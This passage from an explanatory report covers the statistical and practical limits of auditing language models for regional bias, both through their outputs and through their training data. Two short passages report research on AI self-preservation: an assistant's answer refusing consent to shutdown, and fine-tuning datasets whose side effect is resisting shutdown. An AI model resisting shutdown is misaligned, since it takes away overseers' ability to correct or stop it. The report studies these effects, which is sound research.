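The top row matches the earlier example, in which temple weddings became half as common. Testing 430 stories from each model would usually reveal that change. An audit with 500 answers from each model would miss the difference between 50% and 53% about 84% of the time.

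Testing for many differences at once produces false positives. Suppose an auditor compares two models on 66 topics in 24 languages, which makes 1,584 comparisons. If the models do not differ at all, about 79 comparisons will still show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. If 100 of the differences are real and the audit detects 80 of them, it will also flag about 74 of the other 1,484 comparisons, so nearly half of its findings will be wrong.

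The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. To detect a difference between 50% and 53%, the auditor would then need about 13,900 answers from each model in every comparison, or 44 million in total. Collecting new answers only for the comparisons that the audit flagged requires fewer answers, and only about four of the 74 false alarms would be flagged again.

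*evalci* (2026) describes a software library that makes such corrections for tests of language models, and warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

### Why one prompt asked many times is not enough

These calculations assume independent answers. A thousand answers to one prompt give a precise rate for that prompt, but its wording or subject may be unusual. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty:

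variance of the average = (V + S/K) / n

The auditor uses n prompts and collects K answers to each. V is how much the true rate varies from prompt to prompt, and S is the average randomness of a single answer. Repeating the same prompts increases K, which shrinks only the S term.

In Miller's worked example, the prompts' true rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which makes V 1/12 and S 1/6. With those values, audits that each collect 3,000 answers can differ widely in precision. The standard error below is roughly how far an audit's average typically falls from the true average.

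| Prompts | Answers to each | Standard error (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 300 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 300 | 9.2 |

Collecting ten times as many answers to the same ten prompts would reduce the error only from 9.2 to 9.1 points.

A translated prompt also adds less evidence than a new one. Miller reanalysed Anthropic models' results on MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. The correct standard error was 1.88 times the one calculated by treating all 2,500 questions as independent, so the results were about as precise as those from 700 independent questions. Regional audits that translate one list of questions into many languages have the same problem.

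Some auditors set the temperature to zero to stop the answers from varying. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour being tested, as in the earlier example, where the British and Indian stories disappeared. When the answer is a single token, auditors can instead read its probability, which removes the randomness without changing the behaviour.

### Answer order and forced choices

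Even with enough prompts, a score can depend on details that should not matter. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's full text instead of its number. These changes often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two auditors who chose different formats could therefore match the same model to different countries.

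A test can also report a false bias if it restricts the answers a model can give. Mazeika and colleagues made models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. Khan and colleagues later found that the study's main results did not hold when a model could also answer that it was indifferent. Without that option, a model with no preference between countries must still name one, and a trivial habit such as picking the first answer can determine its choice.

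*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how hard it is to interpret such choices. The study put 100 prompts to ten models between July and September 2024, once each, mostly through ordinary chat windows. One prompt asked whether Spain or India would win a football final between equally talented teams. The researchers counted how often each model picked a side instead of declining or calling the options equal. Dividing that count by ten gave a score called FAZE:

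| Model | FAZE score |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 | 7.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 6.9 |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 4.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.5 |

The FAZE score does not depend on which side the model picked. A model that chose a side at random for every prompt would get 10, the worst possible score. A model that declined to answer 75 prompts and chose the richer country in the other 25 would get 2.5 and tie for the best fairness score. All five published sample prompts also end with "Answer in a single word", so a high score partly reflects compliance with that instruction. The paper describes FAZE as a screening measure that gives an upper bound on this kind of bias.

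The gap between 9.5 and 2.5 is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the order of the bottom four models. If we assume the prompts are independent, the 0.7 difference between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a standard error of about 0.6.

A forced-choice test can show which country a model favors when it has to choose, provided the auditor records each pick, swaps the order of the options and includes many pairs. The result then applies directly to software that makes a model choose, such as a program that shortlists one of two job applicants. It is much less informative about conversation, where few people ask which of two countries has friendlier companies and a model can explain that it has no basis for an answer. It also doesn't show how often a preference affects a story or travel advice.

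Refusals complicate the comparison further because auditors have to decide how to count them. *BiasLab* (2026) tested models on disputed questions about the workplace. One model, GLM-4.7 Flash, gave neutral answers 41% to 55% of the time, depending on the topic, so its bias score was based on only about half of its answers. Leaving out the neutral answers makes such a model look more opinionated than its users would find it. FAZE instead counts every refusal as fair, which can make a slanted model look neutral.

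### Patterns that survive rewording

Some regional patterns persist through many changes to a test. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) asked six decision models to rate the people of 2,000 places from 0.0 to 9.9 for intelligence, morality, attractiveness, likability and work ethic. Decision models return a probability for each permitted label instead of writing text. An unbiased model would give every place the same rating, or random ones. All six models gave lower ratings on all five qualities to places with higher infant mortality, which the researchers used as a sign of poverty.

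The team then reworded the test for two commercial models, Jev-1.14 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, using 500 of the places. The four new versions had a new introduction, paraphrased qualities, a scale from 1 to 5, and a reversed scale on which 0.0 was the highest rating, respectively. Across all versions, the correlation between Jev's intelligence ratings and infant mortality stayed between −0.72 and −0.76 when the prompt gave coordinates, and between −0.83 and −0.90 when it gave a place name. GPT-6 Luna's correlation was weaker, but it was clearly negative in nine of the ten combinations of wording and location format and close to zero in the tenth.

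GPT-6 Luna nevertheless had a bias score near zero for intelligence, attractiveness and morality. The score multiplies the correlation by the spread of the ratings (their average distance from the mean) and by the square of the share of questions answered. With the original wording and coordinates, the published figures for intelligence give:

| Model | Correlation with infant mortality | Spread | Share answered | Bias score |
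| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.48 | 0.10 | 90% | −0.04 |
| Jev-1.14 | −0.75 | 0.59 | 100% | −0.44 |

GPT-6 Luna rated almost every place about 5.0, so its score is less than a tenth of Jev's, although it still tended to rate poorer places lower. A program that rejects places rated below 3 would treat nearly all of them alike, but one that sorts places by rating would tend to put poorer ones lower. Refusals also reduce the score. With coordinates and the reversed scale, GPT-6 Luna refused 61% of the intelligence questions instead of 10%, which alone would cut the score by about 80%.

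These results do not contradict those of Khan and colleagues, who measured how far a model's answers moved when the format changed. Wongso and colleagues instead compared places under the same wording. A new format that raised every rating by one point would count as instability in the survey test but leave the ranking of places unchanged.

In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) deliberately cancel such shared shifts. They had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentences for each of 12 classification tasks, with an X in place of a name. In one sentence, X announces a policy plan but "its funding claims collapsed when partners requested verification". A model should label X's action "not credible" whichever country's name replaces X.

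The researchers replaced X with 228 countries and territories, and in other tasks with 984 politicians or 1,200 companies. They recorded the probabilities that 16 open-weight models assigned to each label in English, Chinese and Russian, using four styles of prompt. For every sentence, they measured how far each country was from the average country, in standard deviations. They averaged the results for each country before testing for significance, to avoid treating the 1.9 billion data points as independent observations.

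Sweden had the highest country average (+0.62) and North Korea the lowest (−1.26). Western industrialised countries averaged +0.28 and the Global South −0.05. Changing the style of the prompt altered the size of the biases slightly but not their direction. The language mattered more, with biases more than twice as large in English as in Chinese or Russian.

The audit's design has weaknesses that its scale cannot fix. Some labels are a matter of degree, such as whether a humanitarian situation is "high" or "critical" in urgency. When a sentence leaves the right label unclear, a person might reasonably use what they know about Syria to choose one, and the audit would count this as bias. To show that the invented sentences are realistic, Elbouanani and colleagues compared results on them with results on edited real text and found correlations from 0.57 to 0.98, but the comparisons covered politicians,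 parties, companies and news sources, not countries.

A shift in probability also may not change the model's final label. Accuracy stayed close to average for most countries, although it was significantly lower for the poorest quarter. North Korea scored 0.10 below average on a common accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

In the entity audit, China and Russia scored lower in their own languages than in English, whereas Waight and colleagues found that chatbots described China's government more favourably in Chinese. The models and tasks differed, and the entity audit's prompts were translated from English. Both results can be right, because labelling a sentence that already contains the evidence is a different task from answering an open question about a government. An auditor who ran only one of these tests could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other kind of use.

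Output audits work best when the test closely resembles the intended use and compares places under identical wording. A company that plans to have a model label news reports by country could run the entity audit almost unchanged. Questions with checkable answers, such as what the national emergency number is, also leave little room for dispute. The direction of a bias is usually easier to establish than its size. *BiasLab* asked each question in two opposite framings. For all six topics, the direction was the same in all 12 languages, but scores for the same topic differed by up to 0.84 on a scale from −2 to +2.

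### Translated questions

When a test is translated from English, a model's poor command of a language can look like bias. *Mind the Language Gap* (2025) used translated test cases and found that models generally appeared more biased in languages with less training data. The models may really be more biased in those languages, or they may misunderstand awkward translations. However, GPT-4o in Catalan had the second-best score of any model and language in the study, which suggests that scarce training data does not always lead to a worse score.

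Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, avoided translated text by collecting 12,000 Reddit posts written in English, Spanish, French and German. Only the search terms were translated. Across six models, Spanish had the largest imbalance for gender and German had the largest for race and religion, so no language was the most biased in every respect. Countries that share a language also differed, with larger imbalances for posts from Australia than from Canada, and for posts from Mexico than from Spain.

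German and Spanish users write about different things, so when an audit uses local text, a difference between the scores may come from the posts rather than the model. Translation keeps the content the same but can make the wording unnatural. If both methods find the same pattern, neither problem is a likely explanation.

### Judges with biases of their own

Auditors who collect thousands of free-text answers usually need an LLM judge to read them. A judge that makes the same kinds of mistakes about every country mostly adds noise, but one whose mistakes differ by country can lead the audit to report a bias that the tested model does not have.

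Suppose a model writes stories about Nigeria and Norway, and none are condescending. A judge wrongly flags 5% of the stories about Nigeria and 2% of those about Norway as condescending. The audit will report a gap of about three percentage points, and around 580 stories about each country will usually be enough to make that gap statistically significant. A larger sample would only make the false result look more certain.

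A judge can miss a bias if it shares the tested model's default region. If both associate "wedding" with a church, for example, the judge may not identify a story with a white dress and bridesmaids as American.

Wongso and colleagues provide some evidence that this is a practical concern. Developers use decision models to grade text, and all six models in the study rated people in poorer places lower. They did not test whether the models also give lower grades to text from those places. They did find a strong position bias in GPT-6 Luna, which chose the first option in 97% of queries when it had to pick one of four nearly identical descriptions of a place.

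The researchers corrected for position by rotating the options. A regional slant is harder to remove, because the auditor cannot swap Nigeria for Norway in a text without changing what the text is about. The best check is to have people label a sample of answers for each region and then correct for the judge's error rate in that region. A judge that is right 95% of the time overall may be much less accurate on the few answers about Central Asia.

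### Whose stereotypes the test covers

The designers of a bias test choose which stereotypes it looks for. Many tests of gender bias check whether men are linked to careers and women to families, a contrast borrowed from psychology. In *Towards Region-aware Bias Evaluation Metrics*, Borah, Garimella and Mihalcea (2025) checked whether this contrast holds in web text from different parts of the world. They trained a separate set of word embeddings for each of six regions, using 282,000 English samples per region. Word embeddings represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts.

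A positive score below means that male words are closer to the first topic and female words to the second.

| Region | Career and family | Maths and arts | Science and arts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | 1.798 | 1.429 | 1.247 |
| Asia | 1.508 | 1.187 | 0.330 |
| Europe | 1.610 | 0.334 | −0.655 |
| North America | 1.885 | 0.703 | 0.036 |
| Oceania | 1.727 | 1.158 | 0.725 |
| South America | −0.574 | 0.532 | 0.912 |

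The career test gives its highest score for North American text and a reversed score for South American text. The science test gives a high score for African text but almost none for North American text, so someone who tried it only on the latter might drop it. A low score on an imported test can therefore mean that a region's stereotypes concern other subjects, and a chatbot could pass the test while repeating those stereotypes.

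Borah and colleagues looked for local contrasts by using software to find topics common in text about women or about men in each region. They then paired topics with similar strengths of association. For Africa, one pair linked women to dating advice and men to religious growth. Volunteers sorted faces and topics by pressing keys, first with the expected pairing and then with the opposite one. Reversing this pair slowed the African volunteers by 0.72 seconds on average, compared with 0.27 seconds for the pair of family and career.

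The evidence for these new contrasts is thin. Each region had only six volunteers, except Oceania, which had none. Some pairs look accidental, such as "Gender and Social Inequality" with "Colonial Wine Industry" in South America. The text was entirely in English and came from three countries per region, so the South American scores may reflect the purposes of English-language websites there, such as tourism and exports, more than what most South Americans write.

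A continent is also a very broad unit. *HERB* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a study of older models, filled in the sentence "People in [region] are [description]" and measured how likely each version was according to a model. RoBERTa, a model from 2019, gave "bald" a fairly low likelihood for Europe as a whole and for many European countries, but a high one for the United Kingdom. An audit that tested only "Europe" would have missed this. Anyone designing a test around local contrasts has to decide how small a region to use. The answer may differ between stereotypes, and some regions have no suitable test.

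### Merging many continuations

Most audits reduce a model's answers to a score, which can conceal where in the text two groups begin to differ. Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Unsaid*, present a tool called TreeTracer that merges hundreds of sampled continuations into one diagram, a method they call stochastic path aggregation. It works in four steps:

1. The auditor writes a prompt with a gap, such as "The [placeholder] person was known for", and chooses two groups of words to fill it, such as Arab and Western nationalities.
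2. The model writes several continuations for each word. In the published examples, 15 words with 15 continuations each gave 225 per group.
3. Software groups sentences with the same grammatical structure, keeps the most common structures, and merges sentences that begin with the same words into a branching tree. A second language model labels words by meaning, so that a river bank and a financial bank stay on separate branches.
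4. The tool goes through the words in the combined tree and calculates how probable the tested model finds each one after both groups of prompts.

The last step helps because sampling can miss rare words. A word with a probability of 0.1% has about an 80% chance of never appearing in 225 continuations. If the word appears for only one group, the auditor can still compare the model's probabilities of producing it for both groups.

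The tool expresses that comparison as a share, P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)), where P(A) and P(B) are the word's average probabilities for the two groups. For GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, the word "religious" had a share of 80.5% for the Arab nationalities. The tree also contained exceptions that a single score would have hidden by averaging. One continuation for "Belgian" was about building a quantum computer, and another mentioned links to a militant Salafist group.

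A share doesn't measure how common the word is. Probabilities of 40% and 10% give a share of 80%, and so do 0.04% and 0.01%, but users would rarely see the word in the second case. The auditor therefore needs the two probabilities as well as the share.

The method also has several of the problems above. The second model's own biases can affect the labels, and also the word lists if it suggests them, although users can correct both. Pelossi and colleagues did not test small changes to the rest of the prompt, such as punctuation. At high temperatures the sentences become so varied that many fit no group, and comparing large numbers of them takes a lot of computing. Calculating the shares requires access to token probabilities.

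Seven computer science students tried the tool and rated it easy to use, but the published scores do not measure whether they found more real biases or fewer false ones. The tree also cannot show omissions, such as a city the model never recommends, because it contains only words the model wrote.

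## Why can inspecting the training data miss a bias?

Testing a model's outputs seldom shows where a bias came from. Auditors can look for the source in the training data if they have access to it, as anyone does for a fully open model such as Olmo 3. But the corpus is too large to read in full, and many biases exist only in the proportions of different kinds of documents, each of which looks normal on its own. Software can search and sort the text or estimate which documents affected an answer, though most of these methods work best when the auditor already suspects a particular bias.

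### Too much text to read

A corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains about 11 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 85,000 years to finish it.

Auditors read samples of the training data, which easily miss rare documents. Suppose one document in 100,000 repeats a hoax about an ethnic minority. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, 100,000 would repeat it. A random sample of 10,000 documents would have about a 90% chance of containing none of them (0.99999^10,000). For a 95% chance of finding at least one, an auditor would have to read about 300,000 documents. At a minute each, that would take two and a half years of full-time work.

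### Slants that no single document shows

A slant spread across many articles can be harder to find than a rare hoax. Suppose two countries have the same crime rate, but 30% of a corpus's articles about one are about crime, compared with 20% for the other. If every article is accurate, an auditor could read any of them and find nothing wrong, because the slant comes from which events reporters chose to cover.

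An auditor would need about 290 articles per country to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, according to the earlier formula for comparing two rates. If one document in 10,000 is about the first country, a random sample would need about 2.9 million documents to include 290 about that country. The auditor would also have to think of counting crime stories.

*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni et al., 2025) sorts types of data bias by where an auditor can measure them. Hate speech and explicit stereotypes appear in single sentences. Most regional and historical biases, such as underrepresentation of a group, outdated text and imbalances between languages, appear only across a whole dataset. People are also poor at spotting such patterns from examples. Mansour and Heckel found that two researchers did far worse than a small classifier at telling C4 text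 from FineWeb text.

### Searching for words and phrases

A search engine for the corpus removes the need to sample. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes one that lists every position in the corpus and sorts them alphabetically by the text that follows each one. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so the program can count them without scanning the corpus. The index takes seven bytes per token, or about 35 terabytes for the paper's 5 trillion tokens.

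*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search text using a compressed index less than half the text's size. A single machine indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days, and the system counts a short phrase in under 0.4 seconds. The researchers used it to look for published test questions that had leaked into web crawls, and found up to 40% of one reading test. This kind of search works well because the auditor knows the exact wording to look for.

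*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's answer and finds every stretch of it that appears word for word in the training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual ones and shows up to ten documents for each, searching 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds. For example, when a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found pages with the same words, so a user could check where the claim might have come from.

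Liu and colleagues warn that a training document that matches an answer did not necessarily cause it. The tool is also poorly suited to finding regional defaults, because it favours unusual wording. In a story about a church wedding, it would probably discard "walked down the aisle" as too common. Even if it kept the phrase and found ten matching pages, those would not show how many other pages describe weddings without an aisle.

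Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a piece of code broke OLMoTrace's long matches into short ones that many documents shared. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a search that also accepts similar words, so that "gold medal" can match "bronze medals". Most searches of a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens take less than 0.3 seconds.

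An auditor has to choose which phrases to search for. Counting "church wedding" and "temple wedding" could reveal a large imbalance, but only if the auditor thinks to compare them. Searching by publisher can't replace phrase searches, because only 12% of the state-media matches that Waight and colleagues found were on known government or news sites.

### Sorting documents by region and topic

Classifiers can label documents without a list of phrases, which lets an auditor compare whole regions. But the labels cover only part of the corpus. Al Ghussin and colleagues could assign a region to only about a quarter of their documents, and they studied topics in a sample of at most 10,000 documents per locale. The sample contained at most 60 million documents, or 0.2% of the total. They also left out locales with fewer than 500 usable documents, where missing text matters most.

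Their software matched clusters of similar documents to the 14 cultural topics. The matches were so uncertain that a language model had to review 99.97% of the clusters. In American English, the final label for restaurant dining was "concepts", and the one for US politics was "demographics". Labels this broad can show that a region's text covers different subjects, but not whether it describes a country favourably.

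Even a very accurate classifier can mislead an auditor about a small group. Suppose one document in 1,000 comes from Central Asia, and a classifier correctly labels 99% of the documents from there and 99% of those from elsewhere. In a million documents, it finds 990 of the 1,000 Central Asian ones but wrongly labels 9,990 others as Central Asian. Only 9% of the documents with that label are actually from Central Asia, so an auditor who measured their tone would mostly be measuring text from elsewhere. The African American Language labels that Deas and colleagues checked had a similar problem.

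### Estimating which documents influenced an answer

Influence functions estimate how much less probable an answer would be if a particular document had been missing from the training data. Retraining the model without that document would answer the question directly, but doing so for every document would take billions of training runs. An influence function instead estimates the change from the finished model:

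1. It calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect the probability of the answer. The resulting list of numbers is called a gradient.
2. It calculates a gradient for the training document in the same way.
3. It measures how closely the two gradients point in the same direction, after adjusting for how strongly the rest of the training data holds the parameters in place.

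Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula:

influence = g(answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(document)

Here each g is a gradient, and H is the Hessian, which contains the information for the adjustment in the third step. A positive score means the document made the answer more likely. The formula assumes that training has fully settled at a minimum, which is rarely true of language models.

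The formula also takes a great deal of computation. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it has 10^18 entries, and researchers have to approximate it. They also need a gradient for every document they want to score. *Influcoder* (2026) describes this much computation as prohibitive for modern corpora and instead trains a smaller model to imitate the scores.

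In 2023, Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. For most experiments, they scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each. Ten million passages contain about 5 billion tokens, or one three-thousandth of a 15-trillion-token corpus.

The results show that the method can find influential passages that a phrase search could miss. In one answer, an AI assistant did not consent to being shut down. For a small model, the most influential passages merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential passage shared little wording with the answer and came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer does not want its crew to leave.

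### When millions of documents share an effect

In the same study, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence on an answer, depending on the question. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the answers they examined drew on many passages.

A regional default probably draws on even more documents. Suppose 10 million wedding descriptions together raise the log-odds of "church" over "temple" by 2, which multiplies the odds by about seven. Each description contributes 0.0000002 on average, and errors in estimating its influence could easily hide an effect that small. Even with perfect influence scores, the top hundred documents would be ordinary accounts of church weddings.

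Influence scores can also miss a bias that is spread across many similar documents. Removing one wedding page changes almost nothing while millions of similar pages remain, so every page could score near zero even if removing all of them would change the model's stories. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar, lists this as a limitation of its method.

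Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the right training text when researchers already know which text that is. They trained one model with the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or a fact, and a second model without them. For questions that only the first model got right, they checked how many of the ten sentences ranked as most influential came from the removed set. The best method reached 86% for one grammatical pattern, the use of "there are" with words such as "few". For facts, the best figures were 35% on a general corpus and 26% on Wikipedia.

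Many of the other sentences were related to the question. On Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France. Averages were more dependable than lists, because in most tests the removed sentences had a higher average score than the rest of the corpus. An auditor who already suspects a group of documents, such as government scripts, could compare its average influence with that of similar text. A list of top documents is less likely to reveal a group that nobody suspected.

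Newer methods for estimating how training data affects a model are improving, but from a low starting point. *STRIDE* (2026) compared such estimates with the results of training models of up to 1.38 billion parameters on 256 different subsets of the data. Predictions from TracIn, an older gradient-based method, had a correlation of only 0.09 to 0.15 with the real effects, where 1 would be perfect. *STRIDE*'s own method was more accurate and much faster, while some competing methods were too slow to finish on the largest model.

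### Retraining without the suspect text

The most direct test is to train a second model without the suspect documents, but a small change in the results does not rule them out as a cause. In Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, removing the text that supported known facts lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3% on the 3,221 facts that had enough support in the corpus.

The net change was small because gains partly offset losses. By the published figures, the first model got about 660 of the facts right, and the second got 261 of those wrong. But the second model also got about 160 facts right that the first had missed. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw could stop a model from choosing it as the Czech capital, leaving Prague as the top answer. An auditor who looked only at the average would miss most of these changes.

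About 400 of the facts survived even though the researchers had removed every sentence they could find that named both halves of a fact. The filter may have missed some alternative names, and the model could also have inferred answers from related facts or given common answers that happened to be right. A regional default, such as the assumption that weddings happen in churches, would probably be at least as hard to remove. No single sentence states it, so an auditor would have to decide which of millions of pages imply it. Deleting them all would also remove much of the model's information about weddings, families and churches.

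Cost limits retraining even when the suspect text is easy to identify. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Sindlinger and colleagues trained 270 models to check their influence estimates, and they say they could not afford this at a larger scale. Their largest corpus had 5.6 billion tokens. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens would be about 2,700 times as large. They also trained each model with only one random seed, so chance may explain part of the differences between their models.

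### Does balancing the data balance the model?

Görge and colleagues tested whether correcting a gender imbalance in training data would also correct the model, using a dataset of 50 million tokens from news, Wikipedia and other web pages. Their software counts words for each group, removes strong stereotypes, and rewrites some sentences about men to be about women. A language model checks that the new sentences still make sense.

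The imbalance score is the distance from an equal split between male and female words. In the original data, 71.6% of the gendered words were male, which gives a score of 0.216. Rewriting about 80,000 sentences cut the male share to 58% and the score to 0.080.

They then fine-tuned three models on the balanced data. They also fine-tuned copies on similar data that they had not balanced, since any further training can change a model's scores. These are the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B:

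| Test of the model (score that means no bias) | Before fine-tuning | After unbalanced data | After balanced data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RedditBias (0) | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.55 |
| CrowS-Pairs (0.5) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| BBQ, gender questions (0) | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Sentences about stereotypically male jobs (0) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Sentences about stereotypically female jobs (0) | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

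On the first three tests, fine-tuning on unbalanced data improved the original model more than fine-tuning on balanced data did, so balancing cannot explain the improvement. Balancing made a clear difference only in the last two tests, where the models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a". For stereotypically male jobs, the share of male words fell from about 80% with unbalanced data to 53% with balanced data. For stereotypically female jobs, the share of female words rose from 60% to 74%, probably because the software had changed references to men into references to women but never the reverse.

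Reducing the measured bias in the data therefore changed the models but did not consistently make them less biased. The experiment does not show what balancing a pretraining corpus would do, because these models had already been trained on vastly more text than the balanced dataset's 19 million or so tokens.

Rewriting would probably work even less well for regions. The researchers' careful method reduced the imbalance for religion by only 7%, because most sentences that mention a religion are about that religion. A simpler method reduced it by 47%, but a human checker found that only 6% of its decisions were correct. Place names are likely to cause the same problem, since changing "Paris" to "Lagos" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower makes the sentence false.

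### Predicting what a dataset will do

Auditors would need to retrain models less often if they could predict a dataset's effect by reading it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can do this, using 64 fine-tuning datasets of about 150 prompts and answers each. Training on any of the datasets had a side effect, a change in the model's behaviour on other subjects. For each dataset they saw, machine-learning researchers tried to pick the side effect from eight options, such as resisting shutdown or answering as if it were the 19th century.

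The 21 researchers whose answers counted were right in 63% of 168 trials. Guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets had more than one side effect and any of them counted as correct. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right in 86%. When only the main intended effect counted, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, while guessing would have scored 12.5%.

Ye and colleagues chose the datasets to be surprising, so their study shows how badly reading the data can fail in difficult cases, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary data has hidden effects. The datasets were also for post-training, and none of the eight side effects was a regional bias. A web corpus is far larger and more mixed, so its effects could be harder to predict, or they could be closer to what its overall proportions suggest.

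The model's score is grounds for some optimism. Part of it came from often choosing "resisting shutdown", an effect of 67% of the datasets, but the model did considerably better than the 67% it would have scored by giving that answer every time. Its lead over the researchers was even larger when only the intended effect counted. The model can also read far more than they can. The post-training data for one OLMo 2 model has 1.7 million documents, which is too many for a human team to read closely, but a model could check them in batches.

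## What can outsiders learn when the corpus is secret?

The developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not release their training corpora, so outsiders cannot search or sample them. Outsiders rely instead on the developers' own descriptions, on corpora from open models, and on clues in the closed models' predictions. These sources can show that some kinds of text were probably in a corpus, but seldom how much of the corpus came from each country or decade.

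### What the developers disclose

Developers usually publish a system card or model card with a new model, but these describe the training data only briefly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes a "proprietary mix" of public web information, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* mentions a "large-scale, diverse collection" of web documents, code, images, audio and video. When asked how it acquires data, Google said it used most of the industry's methods, and Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* scored that answer zero.

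Summaries required by European Union law contain somewhat more. The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3 Pro family |
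| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Languages | Strong in English, "substantial" coverage of others | Seven examples, from English to Breton | "Representative of the internet in general" |
| Regions | Aims for broad geographic coverage | Sites from a range of countries | No countries or regions named |
| Dates | Crawled from about March 2013 to May 2026 | Crawled from March 2024 to July 2026 | Knowledge cutoff of January 2025 |
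| Large public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | None |
| Websites crawled | Categories, such as legal and government resources | Categories, such as mathematics sites | Categories, such as educational and research sites |

None of the three gives a share for any language or country. Anthropic lists Korean alongside Basque and Breton as languages with lower volumes of text, although Korean has far more speakers than either. If Google's description is literally true, its corpus has the same imbalances as the web.

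The dates are also ambiguous. OpenAI began in 2015, so either someone else crawled the earliest pages in its corpus or the dates refer to something other than OpenAI's own crawling. Even an exact crawl date would not show when people wrote the text.

Suppose two companies each train on 12 trillion tokens, and Indian websites supply 1% of one corpus and 5% of the other. Both could truthfully publish the same summary, ticking the box for "more than 10 trillion tokens" and claiming "broad geographic coverage".

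The most useful disclosure may be about text written by other models. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of such text, and reports using specialized models to add examples in languages where training data is scarce. An auditor could test whether the named models default to a particular region, a bias they might have passed on. But the summary does not give the amount of generated text in each language.

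### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the format. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the requirement, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

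Finding bias is one of the template's stated purposes. The Commission expects the summaries to help companies that build on a model to assess how diverse its data is and to protect users from discrimination. But it also wants to protect trade secrets, so it does not ask for the exact mix of sources.

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop generative AI systems offered to Californians. The required details mostly concern ownership, copyright and personal information.

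| | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | The languages covered, without shares | No specific requirement |
| Region | Regional characteristics, if readily available, relevant and practicable; geographic characteristics of crawled content | No specific requirement |
| Date | Crawling period and latest collection date | Collection period and date of first use |
| Filtering | Measures against illegal content; general approach to choosing parts of a large public dataset | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose |
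| Sources | Large public datasets and the largest crawled domains | Sources or owners of the datasets |

An auditor could use either kind of summary to spot a gross gap, such as a missing language or a crawl that stopped years ago, but neither law requires the counts needed to detect a slant. The EU template's section on filtering also excludes data selection meant to make a model more capable, which includes the quality classifiers that can remove more text from some regions than others.

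The template's list of crawled websites is its most promising field for a regional audit. Large companies must name the top 10% of domains by amount of content, and small ones the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. An auditor could sort the list by country, but it would omit most small websites and would not show how much text came from each site. It also would not reveal copied text, such as government scripts on a manufacturer's website.

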